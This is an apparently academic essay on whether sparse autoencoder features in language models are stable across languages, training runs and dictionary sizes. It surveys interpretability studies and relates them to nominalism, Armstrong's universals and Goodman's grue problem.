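In *One Language, Two Scripts*, Karne (2026) used Serbian, which people write in both Latin and Cyrillic letters. A fixed rule converts one script into the other without changing the meaning, but Google's Gemma 3 models split the two versions into entirely different tokens. Karne gave five of these models 30 sentences, along with paraphrases and unrelated sentences, and recorded which SAE latents were active at the last token. Karne measured overlap by Jaccard similarity, the number of latents active for both sentences divided by the number active for either. If one sentence activates latents 1 to 4 and another activates latents 2 to 5, they share three of the five, so the similarity is 0.6.

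The same Serbian sentence written in the two scripts had an average similarity of 0.58, compared with 0.28 for unrelated sentences. If every sentence activated 100 latents, the two versions would share about 73 and unrelated sentences about 44. Paraphrases in a single script averaged 0.54, so changing some of the words altered the active latents at least as much as changing the script, which changes every token. If most latents detected particular tokens, the two versions should have been no more similar than unrelated sentences. But Karne did not change any latents, so we don't know whether the model uses the shared ones. Serbian speakers also often use both scripts, so a model has many chances to learn which spellings are equivalent, which is easier than recognizing meaning.

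### The opposite of "small" in three languages

Lindsey and colleagues also tested whether Claude 3.5 Haiku uses such shared states, in the same study as the Dallas experiment, published on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread. They traced how the model completes "the opposite of 'small' is" in English, French and Chinese. Their map for each language contained features for smallness, for finding an opposite and for largeness, and these were largely the same in all three. Other features were specific to one language. Some detected the language from cues such as the opening quotation mark, and others promoted its word for "large".

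Of the 27 features the researchers had grouped as multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts. Only 10 influenced the answer enough to appear in the simplified map for every prompt. The model therefore shares some features across languages without relying on them equally in each.

The researchers then changed one part of the computation at a time.

| Part changed | Intervention | Model's answer |
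|---|---|---|
| Operation | Suppress the "antonym" features and add "synonym" features from an English prompt | A synonym of "small" in the language of the prompt |
| Word | Replace the "small" features with "hot" features from an English prompt | The opposite of "hot" in the language of the prompt |
| Language | Replace the features that detect the prompt's language with those for another language | The opposite of "small" in the new language |

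These swaps are much better evidence than overlap alone, because features taken from an English prompt had the expected effect in French and Chinese. They also show that the operation, the word and the language are at least partly separate states. However, the synonym swap changed the answer only at about four times the features' normal activation, and the researchers used six times. Still, this threshold was roughly the same in all three languages, which would be a surprising coincidence if each language had its own mechanism.

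Although the features for largeness were language-neutral, they often promoted the English word more directly than the French or Chinese one, so Lindsey and colleagues describe English as the default output. This does not mean that the features are really English ones. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on equal amounts of French, German, Arabic and Chinese, with no English, and it also developed features that were active across languages.

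### What a feature that connects many wordings is about

Beckmann and Queloz explain why training would produce such features. Training text describes the Golden Gate Bridge as "San Francisco's most famous landmark", as an orange bridge and by its names in many languages, and similar text tends to follow each description. Linking these descriptions to one internal state helps the model predict that text. On this account, a feature connects different manifestations of a single thing, much as a concept lets a person recognize something under different descriptions. The manifestations can include symbols and code as well as words. Beckmann and Queloz mention an "eye" feature that responds to descriptions of eyes in several languages, to the colon in a typed smiley and to lines of code that draw an eye.

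They add that a feature for the bridge must be specific as well as sensitive, so its strongest activations should occur only when the text or image involves the Golden Gate Bridge. Meeting both conditions is still not enough to show what the state is about, because any system that predicts text efficiently will have internal variables that correlate with whatever produced the text. Beckmann and Queloz, like Harding, therefore ask whether the model uses the state and, on some theories, whether the state can be wrong.

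Harrasse and colleagues found features that connected the Arabic word "qalb", meaning "heart", with an older sense of change or transformation, and concluded that the model had recovered a historical link between the meanings. But Arabic words for turning and changing share the root letters q-l-b with "qalb", so the features might instead respond to the shared spelling.

Beckmann and Queloz think that steering the bridge feature demonstrates that it has a causal role. The antonym swaps are more convincing on this point because they show that shared features help the model reach correct answers, whereas the steered model falsely described itself as a bridge.

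### Whether shared latents do the same work

*"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) describes the evidence for language-neutral representations as mixed, because one direction appears to control refusal in many languages but the effects of other steering depend on the language. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) reports that latents for toxic text overlap unevenly across languages, and concludes that they are neither fully language-neutral nor purely language-specific.

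A latent that recurs across languages may also have little effect in any of them. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Recurrence Is Not Enough*, searched Gemma 2 for latents that start a translation, using four settings with different combinations of languages. Twenty-two latents passed their selection tests in all four. The researchers then removed each latent or doubled its strength, and measured translation quality. Only one latent consistently improved translations when strengthened and worsened them when removed. It did so in all 23 settings they tried, including some without English. A separate search of Gemma 3 also found 22 recurring latents, one of which had the expected effects in almost every setting.

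The result of one in 22 depends partly on the criterion. Removing a different Gemma 3 latent lowered the quality score by 10 to 20 points in all four original settings, far more than removing the successful one, but strengthening it also did harm. This could be because the latent was already at its best strength or because removing it disrupts the model. But most of the recurring latents had small or inconsistent effects, so recurrence is weak evidence of a shared role.

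In *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*, Bogdanov and Huang (2026) tested whether latents play the same role in different languages. Five small models solved the same school mathematics problems in six languages. For latents active in two languages, the researchers replaced the strengths in one with those from the other. This usually disturbed the model's next prediction less when both texts concerned the same problem than when they concerned different ones. But the proportion of active latents shared by two languages varied between models, from 4–6 per cent in a Llama model to 87–96 per cent in a Gemma model. The sparse autoencoders for Llama were trained on less than half as much data as those for Gemma, which may explain some of the difference.

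Bogdanov and Huang also trained a second set of SAEs to give similar descriptions of activations from the same problem. The descriptions became more alike at nearly every layer, but exchanging latents became more disruptive per latent at all 16 Gemma layers. Two activations can therefore have more similar descriptions without being better substitutes for each other.

SAE latents sometimes do not match the causes of a model's output. Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, copied the activation at the end of one translation prompt into another. In Gemma 3, this could switch the output to English, and an activation from an unrelated sentence worked as well as one from the same sentence. Adding the average difference between the two groups of activations had the same effect, so the switch behaves like a single direction, but no set of SAE latents reproduced it. At a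 later layer, latents clearly distinguished related languages, yet changing the activation at the same position did not change the output language. A search limited to latents would have missed the direction that switches the output to English and overestimated the causal importance of the later latents.

Shared states may also differ slightly depending on a model's training languages. *Double Trouble* (2026) compared 40 small models and found that adding a second language to the training text shifted how they represented English concepts by more than the normal variation between training runs. This suggests that a feature shared between languages may not be exactly the feature an English-only model would have.

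### "Reasoning" latents that respond to cue words

The best evidence for stability concerns narrow concepts such as smallness. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) examined a much broader concept, reasoning. Researchers usually look for reasoning latents by comparing texts that work through a problem step by step with ordinary web text, and selecting the latents that differ most. But the step-by-step texts also contain more words like "wait" and "therefore", so this method would also select a latent that only detects those words. Ma and colleagues counted a reasoning latent as genuine only if it responded to reasoning, ignored such phrases where there was no reasoning, and stayed active when a paraphrase preserved the reasoning.

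They measured differences with Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. A latent with an average strength of 5 on reasoning texts and 3 on web texts, with a standard deviation of 2, has a d of 1. For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they took the 100 latents with the highest d. They then inserted a few of the tokens or short phrases that most activated each latent into web texts, and calculated d for the resulting change in the latent's strength. The table gives the number of latents in each category for two of the combinations, both using a set of mathematics problems.

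| Effect of the inserted tokens | Category | Gemma 3 12B, layer 22 | Gemma 3 4B, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| d of 0.8 or more | Token-driven | 23 | 63 |
| d from 0.5 to 0.8 | Partially token-driven | 6 | 9 |
| d from 0.2 to 0.5 | Weakly token-driven | 16 | 18 |
| d below 0.2, or not statistically significant | Context-dependent | 55 | 10 |

Across all the combinations, 45 to 90 per cent of candidates fell into one of the three token-driven categories, including those with small effects. In the Gemma 3 and DeepSeek models, the effect was large for 23 to 66 per cent of candidates. Ma and colleagues inserted the tokens in several ways and classified each latent by the largest effect, which makes a high score more likely.

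For each of 248 context-dependent latents, another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, searched for counterexamples to the claim that the latent detected reasoning. Gemini proposed a description of what the latent detected, wrote texts that fitted the description but involved no reasoning, and reworded the reasoning texts that had activated the latent. A text without reasoning counted as a counterexample if it activated the latent at more than half of its highest recorded strength, and a reworded text counted if it activated the latent at less than 5 per cent of that strength. Gemini found both kinds of counterexample for every latent, so none qualified as a genuine reasoning latent. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or "We are given".

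This is strong evidence that the usual method does not find latents that track reasoning reliably. It does not show how often those latents fail, because a determined search can find failures even in a detector that is usually right. The researchers also split their texts into 64-token pieces, which leaves little room for reasoning that develops over a page.

### Why sparsity favours simple cues

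Ma and colleagues also give a mathematical reason why SAEs might pick out cue words. They suppose that a model's activation on a piece of reasoning has two parts:

h = a·v₁ + b·g

Here v₁ is the direction of a cue such as "wait", and a is its strength. The vector g represents everything that differs from one piece of reasoning to another. It varies randomly over k − 1 other directions and has an average squared length of 1, so b sets the size of this complex part. They also assume that the SAE's dictionary already contains all k directions, at right angles to one another. The SAE then uses the strengths that minimize the loss, where λ is again the weight on total strength.

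The best choice is to move every strength towards zero by λ/2, stopping at zero. This costs the cue little. The complex part, however, has a typical strength of only b/√(k − 1) along each of its directions, so most of those strengths disappear when k is large. The theorem limits how much of the complex part's squared length the SAE recovers on average:

recovered share ≤ √(2/π) × e^(−u²/2) / u, where u = λ√(k − 1) / (2b)

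The number u is the cut-off, λ/2, divided by the typical strength. If a and b are both 1, λ is 0.2, and the complex part covers 900 directions, then the cut-off is 0.1, the typical strength is 1/30, and u is 3. The SAE keeps the cue at a strength of 0.9, or 81 per cent of its squared length, but recovers at most about 0.3 per cent of the complex part. If the complex part covered only 100 directions, u would be 1 and the SAE could recover up to about 48 per cent of it. Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for SAEs that keep a fixed number of the strongest items. With 900 directions and ten items, the limit is about 19 per cent.

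The theorem assumes that reasoning has no stable direction. If every piece of reasoning also had a component along one common direction, the SAE would keep that direction just as it keeps the cue. The theorem therefore shows how an SAE could miss reasoning that a model represents in a complicated way, but it does not show that models represent reasoning this way.

### What single latents can miss

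Ma and colleagues acknowledge that a model may spread information about reasoning over many latents, or encode it in a form that no single latent captures. In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) provide evidence that a model's activations contain this information. Most SAEs describe the activation at one token, but they also trained SAEs on activations averaged over passages of 32 to 512 tokens. One of their tests was for backtracking, or abandoning one plan for another. "The route is blocked; let's return and try another" expresses backtracking without the word "wait", but "Please wait by the entrance" uses the word and doesn't express backtracking.

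When the researchers removed the cue words, a latent from one of the passage-level SAEs still detected 66 per cent of the backtracking passages, while latents from two token-level SAEs detected less than 5 per cent. All the SAEs used activations from the same layer of the same model, so the token-level ones failed to isolate information that was present in those activations. This is a good reason not to infer from Ma and colleagues' results that models represent only cue words. But detecting backtracking in a text, like probing for it, doesn't show that the model uses the information when it reasons.

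### Latents for single tokens

Some latents respond only to one token and its variants, and the token-statistics reading seems right about what activates them. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a strict test and found fewer than 400 such latents among about 295,000 for the model GPT-2 Small. The test does not count latents that respond to a handful of different tokens, so the result does not show that the rest track meanings.

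Cho and colleagues used a separate method to select single-token latents in several models, then removed them one at a time. In 178 of 208 combinations of model, SAE and layer, this lowered the model's score for the matching token significantly more than removing comparable latents did. The effects were often small. The average fall was 0.06 for ordinary nouns, which would lower the token's odds by about 6 per cent, and 0.52 for numbers, which would lower them by about 41 per cent. In Gemma 2, removing a late latent lowered the token's score 13 to 30 times as much as removing an early one, but removing an early one disturbed later layers far more.

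The results also differed between families of SAEs, which research groups train with their own methods. With LlamaScope, the token returned to within twice its previous rank after 96 to 98 per cent of removals, which suggests that other latents carried the same information. With GemmaScope, the figure was usually 62 to 71 per cent, but 91 per cent for one model. Cho and colleagues attribute the difference largely to how the SAEs were trained. But they tested LlamaScope only on Llama 3.1 and a DeepSeek model of the same size, and GemmaScope only on Gemma models, so the models themselves may be responsible. Comparisons within Gemma models show that the choice of SAE makes some difference. Most of these latents have effects, but whether the model needs a particular latent can depend on how researchers divided up its activations.

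### What stability means for nominalists

Features shared between languages are a problem for Carnap's version of nominalism, which ties each claim to the words of one language. If the shared features in Claude 3.5 Haiku stood for the English word "small", it would be hard to explain why they are also active on "petit" and its Chinese equivalent. A metalinguistic nominalist can instead use Sellars's dot quotation, which covers words with the same role in any language, and say that the features respond to ·small·s. The antonym experiment tests part of that role, since moving from a word to its opposite is one of the things speakers do with it.

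The experiment is consistent with Sellars's theory but does not confirm it. The roles in his theory concern how speakers use words, and a model could follow those uses with a separate state for each language. The Llama model in Bogdanov and Huang's study may come close to this, since it has few shared latents, but it is not evidence against Sellars.

Features that respond to pictures are harder for the nominalist to explain, because a photograph of the Golden Gate Bridge is not an expression in any language. The nominalist could instead apply dot quotation to the activation itself. An activation that responds to the photograph, supports inferences about the bridge and affects what the model writes might count as playing the role of the bridge's name. One could dispute whether this is similar enough to the role the name plays in human speech.

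An austere nominalist treats a feature's stability as resemblance among many particular activations. This cannot be overall resemblance, because the antonym and synonym features in Claude 3.5 Haiku respond to somewhat similar directions but have opposite effects. The nominalist can better say that two activations agree in the relevant respect when exchanging that part of them leaves the model's later behaviour unchanged, since this is a claim about particular activations and their effects. A follower of Armstrong will reply that a shared causal power is just the kind of universal that science should discover.

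A pattern of relations, rather than any single state, may also stay the same across prompts. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, gave Llama 3 70B descriptions such as "Earth's natural satellite" and asked for the matching word. Each description came after between one and 120 examples of other descriptions paired with their words. For each number of examples, they calculated how similar the model's activations for different concepts were. The correlation between this pattern of similarities and the one with 120 examples rose from 0.80 with one example to 0.97 with 24. So the relations among concepts can remain almost the same while the surrounding text changes. This fits the structural view that Joshi and colleagues favour.

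### Features without a human label

Beckmann and Queloz point out that a model learns whatever distinctions improve its predictions, and that some of these may match no human concept. Wang and colleagues found that only 17.2 per cent of 1,000 randomly sampled latents from a token-level SAE responded to a stable high-level concept, compared with 34.8 per cent for one of their passage-level SAEs. Some of the others can still be labelled, because a latent that detects commas would fail this test but be easy to describe.

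Researchers can find evidence that features are stable without labeling them. Lindsey and colleagues compared paragraphs on many subjects with their translations and counted every feature active in both, whether or not anyone could describe it. The overlap was greatest in the middle layers and was higher than between unrelated paragraphs. Researchers can also test the effects of removing a feature without labeling it, as with the Gemma 3 latent whose removal badly damaged translations. Such results count against the view that features are only labels, because a state can recur and have effects before anybody has named it.

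They reveal much less about content. To test whether a latent stays active under paraphrase, researchers need some idea of which changes to the text should leave it active. If an unlabelled latent stops activating when they reword a sentence, it may depend on the wording, or it may track a distinction that the new sentence no longer makes.

Unlabelled features are also less of a problem for metalinguistic nominalists than they first appear, because the expression "activates latent 273 in layer 12" applies to some activations and not to others, even if no ordinary word does the same. But that expression is defined only relative to one SAE, and a second SAE trained on the same model may have no matching latent.

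## Evidence from repeating the analysis: whether different runs find the same features

An SAE's dictionary starts as a set of random directions, which training then adjusts. Researchers choose the seed, a number that determines the starting directions, as well as the size of the dictionary and the texts that supply the activations. None of these choices affects the language model, so if different choices lead to different latents, the latents may be artifacts of the method rather than features of the model.

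The two-number example shows how this could happen. The activation h = (2, 1) equals 2 of d = (0.6, 0.8) plus 1 of e = (0.8, −0.6), and it also equals 2 of (1, 0) plus 1 of (0, 1). Both descriptions are exact and use a total strength of 3, so they have the same loss, but only the first dictionary contains the bridge direction d. A real SAE has to describe millions of activations or more, and a dictionary that ties with another on one activation may do worse on the rest. Only experiments can show whether fitting so many activations is enough to make separate runs agree.

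### The same data with a different seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order and changed only the random seed. Because latents have no fixed order, Paulo and Belrose used an algorithm that pairs the latents of two SAEs one to one, making the pairs as similar as possible overall. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Each latent has a dictionary direction and a separate encoder direction, which the SAE uses to compute the latent's strength. They counted a latent as shared if matching by dictionary direction and matching by encoder direction gave it the same partner, with a cosine of at least 0.7 both times.

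Two SAEs with about 33,000 latents each, trained on one layer of the small model Pythia 160M, shared 42 per cent of their latents. SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30 per cent. These matches are not accidental, because two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.04. But shared latents can still differ noticeably, because the threshold for a match, a cosine of 0.7, allows an angle of up to 46 degrees.

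Even across nine SAEs trained with different seeds, about 35 per cent of the latents in one had no match in any of the other eight. Some of these were easy to interpret, including one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. So another run may not find the same latent, even if its label is convincing. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way to divide up the activations rather than a list of the features the model really uses.

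A larger experiment suggests that this conclusion is too sweeping. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and counted how often each latent in one SAE reappeared in the others. About 52 per cent of the latents reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other runs, and about 10 per cent reappeared in at most 5 per cent. The test was easier than Paulo and Belrose's because it compared only dictionary directions, and its dictionaries were half the size of the ones Paulo and Belrose used for Pythia.

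Removing stable latents also damaged the SAE's reconstructions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones, although the two groups should have been active about equally often. Unstable latents more often responded to superficial details. The word "substring" appeared in 39 per cent of their automatically written explanations, compared with 11 per cent for stable latents.

Gerasimov and colleagues tested whether the stability could come from the method, as it would if SAEs tended to find the same directions in any data. They trained SAEs on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing. The stable group almost disappeared, even though many latents still received high scores for interpretability. This is good evidence that the stable latents in the trained model reflect something it learned, because the model's design and the method were the same in both cases.

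Two runs could learn identical dictionaries and still differ in which latents are active. Suppose a dictionary contains d, e, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the SAE may use any two of them. One run might describe h with d and e, and another with (1, 0) and (0, 1). Both descriptions would be exact, but d would be active only in the first. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) proved that some dictionaries always allow a second, equally accurate assignment of strengths. They also showed that the strengths are almost fixed if the dictionary items that occur together are distinct enough. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) proposes to make runs more consistent by finding the best strengths for each activation separately, instead of having an encoder estimate them in one step.

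The SAE's design also affects the results. In the GPT-2 experiment, an older design that penalizes the total strength of active latents had 81 per cent stable latents and almost no unstable ones, but reconstructed the model's activations less accurately. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, found that restrictions on an SAE's encoder affect how much the directions of simultaneously active latents overlap. A researcher testing whether two of a model's features overlap therefore has to separate the model's contribution to the measured overlap from the SAE's.

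### Larger dictionaries and features that split

Changing the size of the dictionary raises a different problem, because a larger dictionary can divide one latent into several more specific ones. In one well-known case, a latent for base64 text (data written as letters and digits) split in a larger SAE into three latents, which responded to letters, digits and encoded text respectively. If splitting continues indefinitely as dictionaries grow, no dictionary size gives the right list of features.

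Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether SAEs find "canonical" units, meaning a list that is unique, complete and made of parts that do not divide further. To test completeness, they inserted latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones. If a latent only repeated information that the smaller SAE already had, inserting it should make the reconstructions worse by counting that information twice. But many latents made them better, which showed that the smaller SAEs had missed information and not just described it more coarsely. Of the 1,536 latents in one SAE for GPT-2, 657, including one for the phrase "make sure", had no close counterpart in an SAE half the size.

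To test whether latents divide further, a second SAE was trained on the dictionary directions of the first. It expressed each direction as a sum of about four items on average. A latent for Albert Einstein became a combination of items for science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. From these descriptions, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five candidates 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing.

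The training objective penalises the total strength of active features, which helps explain why large SAEs learn such combinations. Suppose a model represents "blue" and "square" as directions of length 1 at right angles. Describing a blue square with both directions takes a total strength of 2. A single "blue square" direction halfway between them takes about 1.41, so its penalty is lower. With three colours and three shapes, a large SAE has room to learn all nine combinations, and it might learn those instead of the six individual colours and shapes.

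The evidence against completeness is strong for the smaller SAEs, but the evidence that latents are compounds is weaker because the second SAE accounted for only 55 per cent of the variation in the directions it described. That evidence also doesn't show that the model builds its representation of Einstein from those parts. Leask and colleagues are uncertain whether canonical units exist, and advise researchers to choose the dictionary size that suits their task.

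### Good scores from partly random dictionaries

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) suggests that good scores on the usual tests are a weaker reason to accept several different dictionaries than researchers had assumed. The team first built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave four types of SAE exactly 3,200 latents each. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real data, every type explained about 71 per cent of the variation in the activations. But one type recovered 43 per cent of the true directions, while the other three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent, almost all of them among the most common.

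They then trained SAEs on real models while keeping part of each SAE random. In the mildest version, every dictionary direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. The table compares typical scores for these restricted SAEs and ordinary ones. A perfect score is 1.

| Test | Ordinary SAE | Partly random SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variation explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
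| Accuracy of automatic explanations | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Recognizing a concept from individual latents | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The last test replaces the latent strengths for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo", so that the model places Paris in Japan but still says its people speak French. This matters for the evidence from interventions because it shows that researchers can control a model through partly random latents. Training selects which latents to replace, and with more than 70,000 to choose from, it can probably find a useful selection in many different dictionaries. Korznikov and colleagues did not test replacement networks like the one in the Dallas experiment, so it is unclear whether this criticism applies to them.

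"Partly random" directions still have plenty of room for learning. A direction whose cosine with its starting point is at least 0.8 can reach a cosine of 0.6 with a direction at right angles to that point. Learned directions do contribute something, since the share of variation explained fell to 0.58 and the score for changing facts fell to about 0.6 when the researchers fixed the dictionary directions completely. The researchers describe their results as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict against SAEs themselves.

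They also noticed that an SAE's loss levels off early in training, while its directions are still close to where they began. Two seeds could therefore produce equally good SAEs with different latents because they start from different points. The amount of training data also affects which latents an SAE learns. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on smaller samples with one trained on 500 million activations from Gemma 2 2B. With 5 million activations, reconstruction accuracy was already close to that of the largest run, but only 2 per cent of the latents matched under a strict test, compared with 29 per cent at 50 million.

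The artificial data also help to defend realism. The researchers had put the 3,200 true directions into the data, and most of the SAEs still missed them. So when two SAEs disagree about a real model, the model may have no definite list of features, or it may have one that the SAEs failed to find.

### The theory of atomic features

The most developed realist answer comes from Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They take the linear representation hypothesis as a postulate and work out what SAEs should find if it is true. The postulate is that a model's representation of any text x is a sum of fixed directions:

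f(x) = z₁(x)a₁ + z₂(x)a₂ + … + z_M(x)a_M

Here a₁ to a_M are the directions and z₁(x) to z_M(x) are their strengths. The strengths are never negative, and at most K of them are above zero for any one text. M can be much larger than the number of entries in f(x). Peng and colleagues also require that no combination of up to 2K directions comes close to cancelling out, so two different descriptions with at most K directions each cannot produce the same representation. This excludes the dictionary above in which h had two exact descriptions.

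They then prove that the list of directions is unique in the following sense. Suppose another dictionary also meets the no-cancelling condition and describes every representation exactly. It cannot have a smaller K. If it has fewer directions, it needs at least 2K of them for some texts. If it has the same M and K, it is the same dictionary in a different order. Peng and colleagues call the items in this dictionary atoms.

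The proof depends on a richness condition, which requires every combination of K atoms to occur, in proportions so varied that no finite set of simpler combinations could cover them all. If blue and square always occurred with equal strength, for example, a single "blue square" direction could replace the pair and shorten the description. If their strengths varied, that direction alone would not be enough to describe something strongly blue but only vaguely square. Real concepts may not be so independent, since a text about a dog is always about an animal and some concepts may never occur together.

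The theorem does not show that atoms exist. Peng and colleagues point out that its conclusion is so strong that it might be taken as a reason to reject the linear representation hypothesis. The theorem also concerns exact descriptions of every possible text, whereas a real SAE has a limited dictionary and learns from a limited sample.

Their second theorem, which they call the recovery principle, covers this more realistic case. As an SAE grows, it should recover more and more of the atoms, starting with the most common. Let pᵢ be the probability that atom i is active on a text, and let T(m) be the sum of these probabilities for all atoms except the m most common. An SAE with m latents then recovers atom i whenever

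pᵢ ≥ C × T(m)

where C is a constant that does not depend on m or M. The guarantee is fairly weak. If an atom's frequency falls with the square of its rank, a dictionary 100 times as large is guaranteed to recover only about 10 times as many atoms, although SAEs did much better in Peng and colleagues' simulations. The theorem also assumes that the SAE uses a suitable number of items per text and that its loss is within a constant factor of the best possible. Korznikov and colleagues' artificial example suggests that training can fail to get that close. Their SAEs left more than a quarter of the variation unexplained, when the true directions would have explained all of it.

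As an analogy, suppose someone looks out of the same window every day and sees a tree beside a sidewalk. If they had room for very few words, it might be efficient to invent "sidewalktree". But to describe a tree on its own, they would also need a word such as "nosidewalk", and would have to call it a "nosidewalk sidewalktree". With "tree" and "sidewalk" they would still need only two words, and could describe the lone tree with one. So even someone who sees only one street has a reason to adopt the ordinary words.

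### Tests on embedding models

If the theory is right, many latents in a small SAE should also appear in every larger one, SAEs trained on different texts should share latents, and very large SAEs should contain both general and specific latents. Peng and colleagues tested these predictions on two embedding models, which convert a text into a single list of numbers for uses such as search. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents.

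For SAEs with 4,096 latents, about 70 per cent of the dictionary directions had a match with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each of the five larger SAEs. When the researchers compared latents by the texts that activated them, 60 to 66 per cent had a match in each of the larger SAEs.

SAEs trained on different collections of text shared between 26 and 59 per cent of their directions. Principal component analysis, a simpler method that finds the directions along which the data vary most, gave an overlap of at most 15 per cent on the same data, and usually close to zero. Similar data alone therefore does not explain the overlap between SAEs.

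The third prediction offers a new explanation of splitting. In one series of SAEs, a latent for words starting with "a" became less complete as the dictionary grew, and more specific latents, for beginnings such as "ab" and "ap", covered some of those words instead. In the largest SAEs, the general latent returned alongside the specific ones. Peng and colleagues explain this by comparing the latents of smaller SAEs to molecules, which larger SAEs can separate into atoms. Another latent in a small SAE combined mathematical transformations, electrical transformers and the *Transformers* films, which had separate latents in the largest SAE. When the researchers let the smaller SAEs use more latents per text, the "a" latent no longer became less complete, so splitting may result mainly from too strict a limit on that number.

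These results count against the view that latents only become narrower as dictionaries grow. They also fit many of the findings that seemed to undermine SAEs. Paulo and Belrose found that the most frequently active latents tended to recur across all their seeds, and the theory predicts extra latents in a larger dictionary, as Leask and colleagues found. But the tests are not very severe. The theory predicts that "many" latents will match without saying how many, so it is unclear what figure would have refuted it. The persistent latents from the 4,096-item SAEs would also make up only about 2 per cent of the largest dictionaries. The main experiments varied the dictionary size and the training text, not the seed alone.

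Peng and colleagues suggest testing the theory next on the activations inside models that generate text, which may differ from embeddings. They did not intervene on the atoms, so even a complete list would not show which ones have causal effects. The theory also does not determine what an atom represents. An atom that was active on texts about jazz could stand for jazz or for a pattern in how people write about it.

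### Goodman's problem and the choice of vocabulary

The preference for "tree" and "sidewalk" over "sidewalktree" is related to a problem that the philosopher Nelson Goodman described in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). He defined a thing as "grue" if it is green and somebody examines it before a certain date, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every emerald examined before that date is both green and grue. Yet people expect the next emerald to be green, and the evidence so far does not explain why. The predicate "odd-active", from the discussion of natural properties, raises the same problem for activations.

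Goodman argued that whether "green" is simpler than "grue" depends on the language one starts with. English speakers have to mention a date to define "grue", but someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" would have to mention one to define "green". Likewise, a person who grew up with "sidewalktree" could regard "tree" as a complicated word for a sidewalktree with no sidewalk.

To compare vocabularies without assuming either one, Peng and colleagues count how many words each contains and how many it needs to describe a situation. Suppose the possible situations are a tree alone, a sidewalk alone and both together. The ordinary vocabulary needs two words in total. The odd one needs three, because describing a sidewalk alone also takes a word like "notree". Both use at most two words to describe any situation, so the ordinary one is more efficient because it contains fewer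 words.

This result depends on whether we measure the longest description or the average one. Peng and colleagues' uniqueness theorem uses the longest, which favours the ordinary words. But if nine situations in ten contain both a tree and a sidewalk, the odd vocabulary uses an average of 1.1 words per situation and the ordinary one 1.9. A method that rewards short descriptions on average may select the odd words, which is one reason SAEs learn combinations such as "blue square". The atoms are the best vocabulary by one reasonable standard, but other standards could favour a different one.

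The theory also does not solve Goodman's original problem. An item that meant d for activations already on record and e for all others could fit the records perfectly. The postulate excludes such an item before the theorem applies, by allowing only fixed directions. The linear representation hypothesis is thus an assumption about which predicates are eligible, and a sceptic can ask why anyone should trust it for new texts. Goodman thought that people rightly prefer predicates they have often used in past predictions, which he called entrenched.

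A metalinguistic nominalist may favor Goodman's answer because it relies on how people have used words. Armstrong's followers should prefer Peng and colleagues' approach, which could help them identify the few directions that correspond to universals. But an austere nominalist can also accept the uniqueness theorem and treat the atomic dictionary as the most efficient description of many particular activations. Uniqueness would mean there is one best way to sort activations, which does not require a universal for each category.

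### Features that form curves and surfaces

Some features may not fit into a list of atoms. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found that activations for ages, temperatures, days of the week and colours in Llama 3.1 8B lie along smooth curves or surfaces (manifolds), where nearby points have similar meanings. When they moved activations gradually from the typical position for "Wednesday" to that for "Thursday", the probabilities of the model's answers also changed gradually, so the model appears to use this arrangement.

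Suppose a model represents hues as a circle in a plane. An SAE can describe every hue with three directions 120 degrees apart, using at most two at a time. If all hues were equally common, another SAE could do equally well with those three directions rotated by 60 degrees. Each direction in one SAE would then be 60 degrees from its nearest neighbours in the other, a cosine similarity of 0.5. Under the usual threshold of 0.7, the two SAEs would count as sharing no latents, even though both describe the circle perfectly.

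Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this could explain some of the disagreement between seeds. When SAEs divide a curve, they often do so unevenly, with several latents covering one part and mixed latents covering another. Someone who examined these latents one at a time could easily miss the curve.

The repeated runs on GPT-2 support a related explanation, that latents can be unstable because the directions they represent are crowded into a small region of the activation space. Gerasimov and colleagues found that their unstable latents fell largely within the same lower-dimensional region in every run, even though the individual directions changed. They reproduced this effect with artificial data in which 20 of the 100 true directions lay in a single plane. Separate SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly, but a typical latent for those in the plane reappeared in only about a quarter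 of runs. This shows that crowding can cause instability, but it may not cause all of the instability in real models.

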